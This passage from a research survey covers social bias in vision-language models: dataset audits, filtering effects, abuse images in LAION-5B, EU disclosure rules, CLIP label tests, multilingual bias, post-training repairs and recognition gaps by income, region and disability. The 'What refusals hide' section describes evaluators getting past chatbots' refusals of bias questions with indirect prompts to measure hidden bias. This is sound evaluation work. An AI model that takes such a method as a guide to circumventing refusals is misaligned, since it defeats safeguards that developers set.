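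Middle Eastern people are thus about three times as common in these images as in the dataset overall. Matching captions to a word list doesn't establish who did what. A caption with "terrorist" may accompany a picture of a victim or a soldier, and "suspect" and "battery" have innocent meanings. These ambiguities matter less for training than it might seem, because CLIP also learns from which words and faces occur together, whatever the sentence meant. But they do limit how well the table measures how often captions call people criminals.

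An automatic sentiment score shows a similar pattern. Excluding neutral captions, 40% of captions with Middle Eastern people were negative, the highest share of any racial group. The share was 33% for men and 21% for women. Women appear less often than men, but their non-neutral captions are more often positive, so not every imbalance works against the groups that are usually disadvantaged.

Girrbach and colleagues also looked for themes that were unusually common for each combination of gender and race. These included weapons and the military for Middle Eastern men, poverty and hunger for Black women, and pregnancy, flowers and beauty pageants for White women. This evidence is weaker because the themes come from descriptions of each person written by another AI model, which could have introduced some of the stereotypes itself. The race classifier was also trained on images the researchers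 found by searching captions for countries and related terms, which makes it less surprising that "Bollywood" was a theme for South Asians.

The LAION-5B audit used an emotion classifier and found that men were over-represented among the faces it labelled angry, and women among those it labelled happy. The classifier is right only about two thirds of the time on its own test set. If it tends to label neutral men as angry, it would produce the same pattern in a balanced dataset.

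### Whom the filters remove

These audits cover the data left after filtering. To build LAION-400M, LAION used OpenAI's CLIP model to compute the similarity between each image and its caption, and discarded every pair that scored below 0.3. This was meant to remove captions that don't describe the image, but it also means that the associations CLIP had learned affected which pairs were left for training later models.

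Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024), in *Who's in and who's out?*, measured the effect of filtering on CommonPool, a collection of web images and their accompanying text that researchers use to compare filters. They took 12.8 million image-text pairs, kept the 30% with the highest CLIP similarity, a standard method, and compared how often pairs from different groups passed.

Captions with words like "lesbian", "gay" and "transgender" passed the filter less often than captions with other identity words. English captions passed 48% of the time, more than those in any other common language, as expected from a model trained on English. Websites from non-Western countries mostly passed less often than Western ones. Among about 11,000 images with a single face, there were 42% more men than women before filtering and 64% more afterwards. Pass rates for men and women differed by only about four percentage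 points, but a small difference changes the mix a lot when a filter keeps so few images. Women in their sixties passed less often than men of the same age, while girls passed more often than boys.

Hong and colleagues call this pattern exclusion amplification, meaning that the filter removes more from groups that were already scarce. The pattern does not hold for race, where scarcer groups did not consistently lose more. Asian-appearing people lost the most images, followed by White, Latino and Black people. This ranking is uncertain because the method for sorting faces by race relied on CLIP, the model being tested.

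The filter also favored some stereotyped pairings. Captions that combined "technology" or "career" with words for men passed more often than captions that combined them with words for women, while the reverse was true for "queen" and "girl". Hong and colleagues note that these results do not prove that CLIP rejects a pair because of who is in it. Some groups may appear more on websites with sloppy alt text, in which case a fair filter would also remove more of their pictures, with the same effect on the dataset.

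Word lists have a similar effect on text. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) rebuilt the C4 corpus without its list of "bad" words and studied the roughly 30 million documents the list had removed. They sorted a sample of 100,000 into 50 topics. Only 16 topics, with 31% of the sample, were largely sexual. Others were about medicine, science, law or politics.

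The list was most likely to remove documents that mentioned sexual orientations. Dodge and colleagues read a small sample of the removed documents and judged that 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual. Most of the documents in this sample were therefore the kind the list was meant to remove, but it also removed a good deal of ordinary writing about same-sex marriage and dating.

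Dodge and colleagues also estimated each document's dialect with a model trained on tweets. The word list removed 42% of the documents in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those in White-aligned English. Still, the list is not the main reason that C4 has so little African American English. Only 0.07% of documents in the finished corpus are in that dialect, and based on the removal rates, the share would have been only about 0.11% without the list. Most of the shortage must come from what people publish on web pages, from C4's other filters, or from the dialect model failing on documents longer than tweets.

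Doing without such filters also causes problems. *SoUnD Framework* (2023), which proposes a way to audit how datasets depict people, found that captions in LAION-400M closely associate queer identity terms with sexual topics. Even for "heterosexuality", the most frequent topic was a category of gay pornography. A model trained on these captions could easily learn that "lesbian" refers to a genre of pornography. But filtering out sexual content could remove nearly half of the captions that contain certain identity terms, leaving the model with much less to learn from. *SoUnD Framework* suggests adding other data after filtering to restore the balance, or tagging the sexual content so that a model can recognise it without producing it. Both take more work than deleting data, which may be why deletion is so common.

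### Abuse images in LAION-5B

In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* that LAION-5B contained images of child sexual abuse. He compared digital fingerprints of the dataset's images with those of known abuse material, then used classifiers and searches for similar images to find more. According to 404 Media, he found 3,226 suspected images, and outside organisations confirmed 1,008 of them. LAION withdrew LAION-5B and LAION-400M.

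In August 2024, LAION released Re-LAION-5B, a cleaned version of LAION-5B (LAION, 2024). It had checked the dataset's links and images against more than 16 million fingerprints from child protection organisations and removed 2,236 links. LAION calls this number an upper bound because many of the links were probably dead. The upper bound applies only to material the organisations already knew about, since a fingerprint list cannot identify new images. LAION also removed links that Human Rights Watch had reported for exposing private details of children. The new version has 5.5 billion image-text pairs.

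These images are a tiny fraction of the dataset, but each one records a crime against a child, and anyone who downloaded the full dataset may have obtained a copy. LAION had filtered for such material before the first release, and it now says that filters alone are not reliable enough. This supports the argument in "Stochastic Parrots" that people should not collect more data than they can examine. Cleaning the dataset did not change the models already trained on the old version, including early Stable Diffusion.

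For the stricter of its two new versions, LAION also removed 176 million pairs that a classifier rated as probably unsafe, most of them presumably sexual. If the captions are like those in LAION-400M, this probably also removed a disproportionate number of pairs with queer identity terms in their captions.

### Has documentation debt shrunk?

Researchers have documented LAION and C4. Girrbach and colleagues documented hundreds of millions of LAION's pictures four years after their release. The descriptions are statistical and come from fallible classifiers, but they are much better than nothing. Researchers could produce them only because the data was public. LAION pointed out in 2024 that the makers of closed models such as GPT, Claude and Gemini, and of downloadable ones such as Llama and Mistral, did not disclose how they built their datasets.

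The European Union's AI Act now requires anyone who puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, including providers of free, open-source models, to publish a summary of the training data. According to the Spanish government's data portal, datos.gob.es (2025), the duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and older models have until August 2027 to comply. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

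The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) requires providers to name their large public datasets and describe their other sources, such as user data or text from other models. For scraped material, they must list the top 10% of web domains by amount of content, with a lighter rule for small companies. They report the amount of text, images and other media only by choosing among three very broad ranges, and they need not reveal the exact mix of sources.

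One stated purpose of the summaries is to help companies that build on a model judge how diverse its data is, so that they can protect people from discrimination. The summaries can help a little with this. A company in Nairobi, for example, could take a list dominated by American shopping sites and stock-photo agencies as a warning. But the template does not cover how many women or Black people appear, the words used for them in captions, or whom the filters removed. The Commission left providers' methods of curating data confidential to protect trade secrets.

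Some providers had published summaries by March 2026, when *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026) assessed them against a common framework. Even a flawless summary would not let outsiders repeat the LAION audits, because they would need the images themselves to count the people in, for example, the collection used to train Google's SigLIP 2. As of 2026, the law requires companies to disclose roughly where their data came from, but disclosing the information that matters most for under-represented groups is voluntary.

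### From the data to the model

What an audit finds affects people only if models learn it. For gender, the association scores that Girrbach and colleagues measured in CLIP largely followed the proportion of women in the pictures captioned with each word. If $y_c$ is the score of a word $c$, such as "sailor" or "homeowner", and $\hat y_c$ is the score that the best-fitting straight line predicts from the pictures, the quality of the fit is

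$$R^2=1-\frac{\sum_c (y_c-\hat y_c)^2}{\sum_c (y_c-\bar y)^2}$$

where $\bar y$ is the average score. It equals 1 if the line predicts every word's score exactly, and 0 if it does no better than guessing the average each time. The best fit, 0.71, came when Girrbach and colleagues probed the model with pictures from LAION-400M itself. The pattern held for 12 CLIP models. Curved lines improved the fit by only one to three percentage points, so most of what remains unexplained has some other source.

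They then repeated the comparison for image generators. Two early versions of Stable Diffusion produced 100 pictures for each of 3,710 words, from prompts like "A picture of a sailor". They used the proportion of women in those pictures in place of the association score, and the $R^2$ was 0.64 for one version and 0.63 for the other. The fit is impressive given that Stable Diffusion was trained on parts of LAION-5B, not LAION-400M, and processed its prompts with a text encoder that OpenAI had trained on other data. The datasets probably contain much the same associations.

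Simple counts predict roughly 60% to 70% of the variation in gender bias between words, but this does not show whether the models exaggerate the bias in the data. Suppose women appear in 70% of the training pictures for one word and 30% for another, and a generator turns these into 90% and 10%. A straight line fits this perfectly, although the generator has doubled each word's distance from an even split. Girrbach and colleagues also did not change the data and retrain a model, which would be the most direct test of cause and effect.

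The comparison for race was inconclusive because there were too few pictures, so the shortage that an audit is meant to expose can also prevent researchers from tracing its effects. As a result, researchers have not shown that the audit's most alarming finding, the tripling of Middle Eastern people among crime captions, affects the models. It probably does, given the results for gender, but the size of the effect is unknown.

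Dodge and colleagues found a small parallel in text. They asked a model pretrained on C4 many questions that forced it to choose between two ethnic groups, such as which of two women was a bad driver. Its answers favoured "Jewish" and disfavoured "Arab". In C4, 73% of the emotionally loaded words near "Jewish" were positive, against 66% near "Arab". This is consistent with models absorbing such associations, but it compares only two groups, and Dodge and colleagues say they did not show a causal link.

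The number of people from each group in a dataset is also a limited guide to a model's behaviour. Dominguez-Catena and colleagues cite their earlier work on models that recognise facial expressions, where unequal numbers of men and women had only modest effects but stereotyped associations strongly influenced the predictions. A dataset with equal numbers of women and men could therefore produce a worse model than an unequal one if most of the women in it are smiling. Counts cannot establish how accurate a model will be for a group, because accuracy depends on how varied the group's pictures are and how much of what the model learns from pictures of other people applies to that group.

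## Tests of trained models for derogatory labels and stereotypes

Dataset audits show what a model could have learned. Researchers check whether it did by giving the trained model portraits and words and recording which words it matches to which portraits. OpenAI ran such a test on CLIP in 2021, and many later tests are variations on it.

### OpenAI's test of CLIP

The portraits in this test came from FairFace, and the list of 21 labels mixed descriptions of race and gender with three crime labels ("thief", "criminal" and "suspicious person") and four non-human ones, mostly apes. CLIP gave 4.9% of the portraits a non-human label. It gave 16.5% of men and 9.8% of women a label related to crime. Agarwal and colleagues also broke the results down by race:

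| Perceived race | Crime-related label | Non-human label |
|---|---|---|
| White | 24.9% | 5.5% |
| Indian | 24.4% | 7.6% |
| Middle Eastern | 19.7% | 2.0% |
| Black | 16.4% | 14.4% |
| Latino | 10.8% | 3.7% |
| Southeast Asian | 4.4% | 1.9% |
| East Asian | 1.3% | 0.0% |

CLIP was nearly twice as likely to give Black people a non-human label as any other group, repeating the kind of error behind the Google Photos scandal. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* reports that CLIP recognised gender correctly more than 95% of the time in every racial category, so unclear pictures alone do not explain these labels.

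The crime column is more surprising, because White people have the highest figure. The likely reason is that labels compete for each picture. *Identifying Implicit Social Biases in Vision-Language Models* (Hamidieh, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) notes, in a summary of earlier work, that CLIP links White people to the word "white" less strongly than it links other groups to their own labels. Captions on the web rarely mention that somebody is White. "White man" therefore gets a low score for a picture of a White man, and "criminal" can beat it with a mediocre one. If "East Asian woman" fits a picture very well, "thief" is unlikely to score higher. The crime column thus partly measures how well the harmless labels fit. This makes the result for Black people and apes look worse, because captions do tend to mention that someone is Black, and the harmless label was still outscored one time in seven.

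Adding the label "child" cut the rate of crime-related and non-human labels from 35% to 4.3% among children aged three to nine, and halved it among people aged 10 to 19. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that whoever writes the list of labels has considerable power over the harm, and described their tests as preliminary.

They also tested CLIP on portraits of members of the US Congress, using ordinary labels taken from the output of Google's, Amazon's and Microsoft's image-recognition services. CLIP attached words about hair and appearance more often to women, and "executive" and "doctor" more often to men. It attached only four occupation labels more often to women: "judge" and three terms for television newsreaders.

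### Testing without a list of insults

The main objection to OpenAI's test is that people don't normally ask a computer whether a child is a thief or an orangutan, and CLIP has to choose one of the labels it is given. The crime results for White people show that differences between groups can come from the harmless labels, even though every group faced the same list. Changing the test would therefore answer the objection better than pointing out that the list was the same.

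In *The Bias of Harmful Label Associations in Vision-Language Models*, Hazirbas, Sun and colleagues (2024) replaced the insulting labels with the 1,000 everyday categories of ImageNet, plus "people" and "face". They tested models on videos that Meta, their employer, had collected of 5,567 people in seven countries who stated their own age and gender. Twenty of the labels would be insulting if applied to a person: 18 kinds of monkey and ape, "pig" and "cockroach". The researchers counted a result as harmful if at least three of a model's top five labels were among these twenty.

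For people with the darkest skin, 72.9% of results were harmful, compared with 21.6% for people with the lightest. With BLIP-2, a newer model from Salesforce, the figures were 44.5% and 6.7%. Both rates were lower, but the ratio between them was larger. For 245 people, one CLIP model produced harmful results in every video. An unlucky pose can't explain that, though cameras that expose dark skin badly might contribute. The pattern for gender was less consistent. A small CLIP model produced harmful results more often for women (57.5%, compared with 27.5% for men), while BLIP-2 did so more often for men (45.7%, compared with 33.6% for women).

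The rule about five labels makes these rates look worse than they are. A model could rank "face" and "people" first and still fail if the next three labels were monkeys, and a cropped human face does look more like a monkey than like a household object. But this is true of both light and dark faces, so it doesn't explain the gap between them.

Hamidieh and colleagues did away with competing labels altogether. They compiled a list of 374 words in ten categories, such as crime, occupation and religion, and called it So-B-IT. For each word they wrote a caption, such as "a photo of an ambitious person", and retrieved the 100 FairFace portraits most similar to it. If $q_g$ is the share of those 100 portraits that show group $g$, and there are $n$ groups, their measure of balance is

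$$E=-\frac{1}{\log n}\sum_{g=1}^{n}q_g\log q_g$$

This equals 1 if all groups appear equally often and 0 if only one appears. With 90 men and 10 women, it is 0.47.

In tests of four CLIP models, gender imbalance was greatest for occupations, and racial imbalance was greatest for words about religion, politics and education. In a model trained on 2 billion LAION image-text pairs, more than half of the portraits retrieved for "homemaker" showed Indian women, who would make up about 7% if the model ignored race and gender. The portraits retrieved for "CEO" showed White men. Among words about behaviour, "ambitious" had the strongest association with men and "bossy" with women.

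In the same model, similarity to "terrorist" was 1.05 standard deviations higher for Middle Eastern people than for everyone else. The crime word most associated with Black people was "felon", at 0.37, and the one most associated with White people was "psychopath", at 0.32. The "terrorist" result fits the over-representation of Middle Eastern people among the crime captions in LAION-400M. This makes it more plausible that those captions are the cause, but doesn't prove it.

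Looking only at the top 100 exaggerates differences between groups. If similarity scores follow a bell curve, a group whose average is half a standard deviation higher will be about five times as common as others in the top thousandth. But image search also shows the highest-scoring images first, and few users scroll past the first hundred. Hamidieh and colleagues also argue that only the model's own bias can explain the results, because each picture shows just a face. This slightly overstates the case, since the pictures also show expressions and sometimes hats or headscarves.

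### Other languages

All of these tests were in English. Al Sahili, Patras and Purver (2025), in *Breaking Language Barriers or Reinforcing Bias*, tested three multilingual versions of CLIP in ten languages, including Hindi, Xhosa, Turkish and Finnish. They concluded that each had a stronger gender bias than its English-only baseline, and that the text encoder's design affected how far English stereotypes spread.

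The main example is NLLB-CLIP, which combines CLIP's image encoder with a text encoder from Meta's translation system. Its developer trained this single text encoder to match pictures with English captions machine-translated into 200 other languages, so sentences with the same meaning get similar representations in every language. Finnish has one pronoun for "he" and "she", but a Finnish caption about a nurse will still have a representation close to that of the English caption, and so close to those of pictures that English speakers on the web caption with "nurse". The model can therefore associate captions in a language with stereotypes that its speakers' own captions might not contain.

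The mechanism is plausible, but the study is weak evidence for it because its text and detailed results are inconsistent. In English, the gender skew for crime labels on FairFace was 0.87 in M-CLIP, against 0.23 in the OpenAI model of the same size, and 1.00 in CAPIVARA-CLIP, against 0.45 in a comparable open model. Both comparisons fit the conclusion. For NLLB-CLIP, the gender skew is 2.58 in the text, but in the detailed results 2.58 is the skew for race and the gender skew is 0.07, far below the 1.19 of its English counterpart.

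The comparison for Turkish, Farsi and Finnish, which lack grammatical gender, has the same problem. Al Sahili and colleagues report an average gender skew of 3.11 for NLLB-CLIP and only 0.06 for M-CLIP, but the detailed results for FairFace average about 0.3 for NLLB-CLIP and 0.5 for M-CLIP, which reverses the order. M-CLIP is also an awkward contrast because its developers trained its text encoder to reproduce CLIP's English embeddings for translated captions, so if anything, one would expect it to carry over more from English than NLLB-CLIP.

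Results in one language are a poor guide to results in another. M-CLIP's gender skew for crime labels ranged from 0.07 in Xhosa to 1.27 in Turkish on the same portraits. Some of this variation may come from the translated labels, which an AI model produced and people only partly checked, but developers with Turkish-speaking users should still test in Turkish.

### From embeddings to search results and chatbots

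An association inside a model matters more if it affects what users see. In *Biases Propagate in Encoder-based Vision-Language Models*, Ghate, Charlesworth and colleagues (2025) tested whether such associations affect retrieval, in which a model finds the texts that best match a picture, or the pictures that best match a text. They used two CLIP models and BLIP-2, with portraits of Black, White and Asian women and men who had stated their own race and gender.

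One of their experiments used 1,000 portraits of Black women, many of them blends of real photographs. For each portrait, they measured how much more similar it was to 25 very positive words than to 25 very negative ones. They then had the model retrieve the 500 best-matching sentences from about 20,000, all of the form "This is the word happy", and averaged people's pleasantness ratings for the words in those sentences. They ranked the portraits by each of the two scores and computed the correlation between the rankings. A correlation of 1 means the rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated.

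The average correlation over 114 such analyses was 0.83. In 42 of these, the researchers were only checking that the method worked, for instance by testing whether pleasant pictures retrieved pleasant words. The four experiments on bias had averages between 0.78 and 0.91, so leaving out the checks changes the overall average little.

This is good evidence that bias scores for CLIP predict what a search engine built directly on CLIP will return. The link is less surprising than it may seem because both numbers come from the same similarities between the same pictures and largely the same kind of words. Ghate and colleagues reply that the link is not automatic, since it varied by group. When BLIP-2 retrieved pictures for phrases about a group, the correlation was 0.86 for White women and 0.51 for Asian men. They also compared portraits or phrases within each group, so the correlation doesn't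 directly measure how much of the gap between groups carries over into search results. That gap was large in the models, where Black women had the most negative associations and Asian women the most positive.

The link seems to weaken once a developer builds CLIP into a chatbot. In *From Global to Local*, Ramos, Hirota and colleagues (2025) took ten CLIP models with similar accuracy but different amounts of bias and connected each to the same language model. They trained only a small connector between the two, using the same data each time. They measured bias in how the ten systems described pictures and answered questions about them. None of the 28 correlations between this bias and the original CLIP bias was statistically significant, and the strongest was 0.61.

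With ten models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.65 to be significant, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. Ramos and colleagues also offer an explanation for a weak effect. Training the connector raised the average similarity of the ten systems' image embeddings from 0.940 to 0.994, and if the systems converge, differences between the original CLIP models stop mattering. The systems could still all be biased to about the same degree.

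The same researchers found that the choice of test pictures can change which model looks fairest. Of 29 CLIP models, the one with the fourth-lowest gender bias overall showed the most bias on pictures with guitars.

### What refusals hide

Developers can also train chatbots to decline to answer some questions. In *Guardrail-Agnostic Societal Bias Evaluation in Large Vision-Language Models*, Hirota, Boone and colleagues (2026) tried four older bias tests with questions such as whether the person in a picture is a CEO or a secretary. Depending on the test, GPT-5 refused 49% to 97% of the questions and Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused 81% to 100%, though newer versions have since replaced both models. Refusing is sensible, but it leaves testers with few answers to analyse.

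Hirota and colleagues therefore attached a FairFace portrait with the note "I've attached my photo" and asked for something unrelated to the person pictured, such as a story about an imaginary person or an explanation of linear algebra. No model refused. The researchers then compared the responses across users of different genders and races. They accepted stories whose hero shared the user's gender, but thought the hero's job should not depend on the user's gender.

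All 20 models responded differently to users from different groups. Stories for men more often featured mechanics, and those for women more often featured nurses. GPT-4o wrote about middle-class characters for White users and poor ones for Black users, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet tended to explain physics in more technical terms to White users. On a scale from 0 (no difference) to 100, GPT-5 scored 14.5 for gender and 16.8 for race in the stories. The 16 open models scored between 21 and 48 for gender. Even an unbiased model would score above zero, because 500 stories per group will differ somewhat by chance, so the scores are better for comparing models than for judging how biased any one model is.

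Refusals hide at least part of the association. A model that declines to guess a stranger's job can still let a photograph influence the job it gives a fictional character. The lower scores of the proprietary models suggest that their developers have also weakened the association itself, though outsiders can't tell how. Safety training alone doesn't explain the lower scores, since Google's open Gemma 3 models had it and often did worse than models without it. Hirota and colleagues suspect that continued monitoring after release makes the difference, but they did not test this.

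Rezaei, Asgary and Jalili Sabet (2026), in *Melange*, found that caution learned from text carries over poorly to pictures. They gave 23 open chat models questions with three possible answers: one person, another person, or "unknown". For example, a man and a woman are late for a board meeting, and the question is which of them was the secretary. The right answer is always "unknown". They asked each question twice, once in words alone and once with a generated picture of the two people in place of the description.

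With pictures, the share of "unknown" answers fell for every model, by 29 percentage points on average. When asked, the models correctly identified the relevant difference 90% to 95% of the time. When they did pick a person, they followed the stereotype about three quarters of the time, where chance would give half. These results also strongly counter the complaint about forced choice, because the models picked people even though they had a harmless option. However, an image generator made the people in the pictures, and its stereotypes may have affected their clothes or expressions, although human checkers removed pictures with unintended differences.

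Refusals can also depend heavily on wording. *When Pointing Becomes Profiling* (2026) studies image encoders that locate whatever a user describes, such as "the man" or "the person with glasses". The researchers trained one to refuse descriptions that nobody can verify by looking, such as those about religion or nationality. On real photographs, it refused 99.7% of requests with words from its refusal training, but 62% of requests with similar words left out of that training. For eight further phrases, including "the immigrant" and "the foreigner", it refused only 12.5%. The encoder's refusal score was still usually higher for these phrases than for harmless ones, so a stricter cut-off would catch more of them, but it would also block some legitimate requests.

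### Repairs after training

A developer can also try to remove the association from a trained CLIP model instead of blocking an answer. In *Data Matters Most*, Al Sahili and colleagues compared three methods, all of which change the text side and leave the image embeddings alone. This takes far less computation than training a new model.

A method called Bias Prompts removes group directions from the text embeddings. In the simplest case there is one direction $a$, of length 1, which points from "woman" to "man". The repaired embedding of a caption $e$ is

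$$e'=e-(e\cdot a)\,a$$

If the embedding of the caption "a photo of a nurse" leans towards "woman", the subtraction removes that lean. The full method removes several directions at once and makes a further adjustment so that pairs like "male doctor" and "female doctor" have nearly identical embeddings. It needs no training data.

Prompt Array adds a few learned tokens, which work like extra words, to the start of each caption. A second model is trained to predict a person's group from the similarity scores, and training adjusts the tokens until those predictions fail. Training also keeps captions close to their pictures. This method needs portraits with group labels. SANER instead adds a small layer after the text encoder and trains it so that a neutral phrase like "a person cooking" is equally far from the versions with "a man" and "a woman". It doesn't change captions that state a gender,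 so a search for "female doctor" still works.

Here are the results for crime labels on FairFace, for a small OpenAI model and a model of the same size trained on LAION-400M:

| Model and repair | Gender skew | Race skew | People given a crime label |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, none | 1.19 | 1.81 | 8% |
| OpenAI, Bias Prompts | 0.11 | 2.95 | 28% |
| LAION, none | 0.45 | 1.64 | 6% |
| LAION, Bias Prompts | 0.47 | 1.75 | 14% |
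| LAION, Prompt Array | 0.71 | 1.51 | 6% |
| LAION, SANER | 0.21 | 1.49 | 10% |

For the OpenAI model, Bias Prompts nearly eliminated the gender skew, but only by raising the rate of crime labels for both genders. With equal numbers of men and women, the original figures mean that about 11% of one gender and 5% of the other got a crime label. After the repair, the rates were about 30% and 27%. A likely reason is that the method also weakens harmless labels such as "black woman", which consist almost entirely of group words, so "criminal" more often scores highest.

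The racial skew rose as well, and the formula suggests why. Apart from a rescaling, the similarity between a picture $v$ and the repaired caption is

$$v\cdot e'=v\cdot e-(e\cdot a)(v\cdot a)$$

The last term depends on how far the picture lies in the direction of "man". If the model places pictures of Black women further in that direction than pictures of White women, removing gender changes the two groups' scores by different amounts, which can open or widen a gap between them. This can be avoided only if gender and race are completely separate in the embeddings.

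SANER did best on the LAION model, where it reduced both skews. But it also raised the share of people whom the model matched with words like "powerless" or "passive" from 2% to 56%. On a larger LAION model, it reduced the race skew for crime labels and increased the gender skew.

Hamidieh and colleagues saw a similar trade-off in a CLIP model that other researchers had adjusted with learned prompts to reduce gender bias. Of the four models they tested, it had the least gender bias and the most racial bias. The original CLIP associated "ambitious" and "rich" most strongly with East Asian people. In the adjusted model, the association of these words with White people was much stronger, and Middle Eastern men were even more closely associated with "terrorist". However, the two models had different image encoders, so the adjustment may not explain all of the change.

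## Recognition accuracy by income, region, disability and race

A model that never produces an insult can still perform worse for some groups than for others. Researchers often measure these gaps for everyday objects with the datasets Dollar Street, which records household income, and GeoDE, which records region.

### Household photographs and income

Dollar Street has 38,479 photographs from homes in 63 countries, each with a label such as "toothbrush" or "light source" and the household's monthly income in US dollars, adjusted for local prices. *Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?* (2019) tested six object-recognition systems on these photographs and found that the systems were less accurate on photographs from poorer homes. Accuracy also rose with income within the 2,221 photographs from India, so differences between countries cannot fully explain the gap.

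At the University of Michigan, Nwatu, Ignat and Mihalcea (2023), in *Bridging the Digital Divide*, ran a similar test on CLIP. They computed the similarity between each photograph and its label, and they also measured recall. If $N$ photographs in the whole dataset have a given label, CLIP's picks are the $N$ photographs most similar to that label, and the recall for income group $g$ is

$$R_g=\frac{\text{photographs from }g\text{ with the label, among the picks}}{\text{all photographs from }g\text{ with the label}}$$

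| Quarter of the photographs | Monthly income | Average similarity, all labels | Recall for "toilet paper" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poorest | $27–195 | 0.233 | 7.3% |
| Lower-middle | $195–685 | 0.250 | 36.7% |
| Upper-middle | $694–1,998 | 0.257 | 69.9% |
| Richest | $2,001–19,671 | 0.256 | 86.5% |

Across all labels, CLIP missed 86.5% of the photographs from the poorest quarter. Recall was unequal in a similar way for 137 of the 199 labels that had photographs from every income group.

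The figures for toilet paper show how one term can cover very different things. In a rich home, the photograph typically shows a white roll, while in a poor home it may show newspaper, leaves, grass or water used for the same purpose. Web captions containing "toilet paper" presumably accompany pictures of rolls, so CLIP gives a picture of grass a low score and may select pictures of other paper products instead.

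It is debatable whether this is a mistake. A person who saw the photograph without explanation would probably say "grass" too, and Nwatu and colleagues acknowledge that they would expect CLIP to do poorly on such examples. "Toilet" is a clearer failure, because an outdoor toilet is still a toilet. CLIP's recall for it was above 80% in the richest group and below 15% in the poorest. Its embeddings of toilets in poor Nigerian homes closely resembled those of backyards in rich Chinese homes.

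Recall makes the gap look larger than similarity does. The poorest group's average similarity is only about a tenth below the highest group average, but photographs from all incomes compete for the same $N$ places, so slightly lower scores can exclude most of a group's pictures. Classification is a less severe test, but it also shows a large gap. *Pinpointing Why Object Recognition Performance Degrades Across Income Levels and Geographies* (Gustafson, Richards and colleagues, 2023) counted CLIP as correct if the right label was among its top five, and found its accuracy 25.7 percentage points lower for low-income homes than for high-income ones.

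If developers filter web data with a fixed similarity cut-off, as LAION did, small differences in similarity would probably cause them to discard more photographs of poor homes than of rich ones, even if all the captions were accurate.

### Regions, and whether progress helps

Ramaswamy, Lin and colleagues (2023) built the GeoDE dataset by paying more than 4,500 people in six regions to take new photographs of 40 kinds of object. This produced 61,940 pictures at $1.08 each. Each object had to be well lit and unobstructed, and to fill at least a quarter of the frame. CLIP recognised 85.8% of the objects from Europe and 78.7% of those from Africa, with the other regions in between.

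The gaps for individual objects were often much larger. CLIP recognised 95% of stoves from the Americas but only 67% of those from East Asia, and over 88% of fences from Europe but about 60% of those from Africa and Southeast Asia. For 21 of the 40 objects, the differences between regions were statistically significant even after a strict correction for the number of tests.

The word "stove" also confused the photographers, who sent in few pictures of stoves until Ramaswamy and colleagues defined it as any electric, gas or induction cooking surface. That definition excludes charcoal stoves, which Dollar Street includes. The photographers were paid workers who needed a phone, and they were probably better off than Dollar Street's poorest households. Both differences from Dollar Street may help explain why accuracy gaps are smaller on GeoDE.

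*Does Progress On Object Recognition Benchmarks Improve Real-World Generalization?* (Richards, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2023) examined whether better models close these gaps, using 98 models that range from older image classifiers to large versions of CLIP. For each percentage point that models gained on ImageNet, they gained about 1.4 to 1.5 points on three harder tests, which include drawings and objects in unusual poses, but only 0.53 points on Dollar Street.

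On Dollar Street, the accuracy gap between Europe and Africa more than tripled from the weakest models to the best, and was 17.0 points for the best CLIP model. On GeoDE, that model's gap was 6.5 points, and there was no clear trend across models.

The tripling is less serious than it sounds, because most of the increase comes from comparison with very weak models, which recognise little from any region. ResNets, an older family of classifiers but stronger than those models, already had an average gap of 14.5 points on Dollar Street. Suppose a weak model correctly recognises about 10% of European photographs and 5% of African ones, and a better model about 50% and 33%. The gap grows from 5 points to 17, but accuracy for Africa rises from half of Europe's to two thirds. People in Africa are better off with the second model, although Europeans gain more.

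More recent evidence is consistent with this. *STAMP* (2026), which proposes a way to predict how well image models will do on unfamiliar data, includes a test on 1,600 Dollar Street photographs. Better models improved accuracy by similar proportions for all income groups, so accuracy rose by more percentage points for higher-income homes. The test covered incomes from $210 to $1,841 a month, which excludes the poorest quarter of the photographs in the Michigan study.

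Targeted training helped much more. Richards and colleagues retrained only the last layer of an ImageNet-trained model, using part of Dollar Street. Accuracy on the rest of the dataset rose from 23% to 77%, and the regional gap fell from 17.1 to 5.5 points. Some of this improvement must come from learning Dollar Street's labeling conventions. But the retrained model also did better on GeoDE, where the gap fell from 4.9 to 1.6 points, so it had also learned something more general.

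### Photographs by blind and low-vision people

Blind people use phone apps to identify objects and read labels, but they cannot easily check whether a photograph is sharp or the object is in the frame. *Explaining CLIP's performance disparities on data from blind/low vision users* (Massiceti, Longden and colleagues, 2023) tested 25 versions of CLIP on two collections of pictures that blind and low-vision people had taken with such apps. Accuracy averaged 15 percentage points lower on these pictures than on two standard collections of web images. The gap ranged from 6.7 points for the best version to 22.8 for the worst.

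These collections show different objects, so the 15-point gap combines the effects of what people photograph and how they photograph it. Massiceti and colleagues therefore ran narrower tests, including one in which CLIP had to pick the right label from a list of 20. When a picture showed a single object, CLIP was right 58.9% of the time for common things like keys, but 41.8% for things that help blind people, such as guide canes and Braille devices. When other items were in view, the figures fell to 50.9% and 25.8%.

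The researchers also estimated how much each flaw in a photograph reduces accuracy when other flaws stay the same. Bad lighting lowered accuracy by 23 points in one collection and 8 in the other, an obstructed view by 9 and 14, and blur by 11 and 1. These flaws generally reduced accuracy no more for pictures of assistive devices than for other pictures, so in a dark photograph of a cane, the lighting and the object are separate problems.

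In the last test, CLIP's accuracy was 7.1 points higher when a description gave an object's colour than when it gave the material. Blind people often describe things by touch, as in "plastic cup", but colours are about four times as common as materials in the captions of three large training datasets.

### Rare objects, ill-fitting labels and difficult pictures

A model may score low on a photograph from a poor home or a blind user because the object is rare in the training data, the label does not fit it, or the picture itself is difficult to interpret. These causes call for different remedies.

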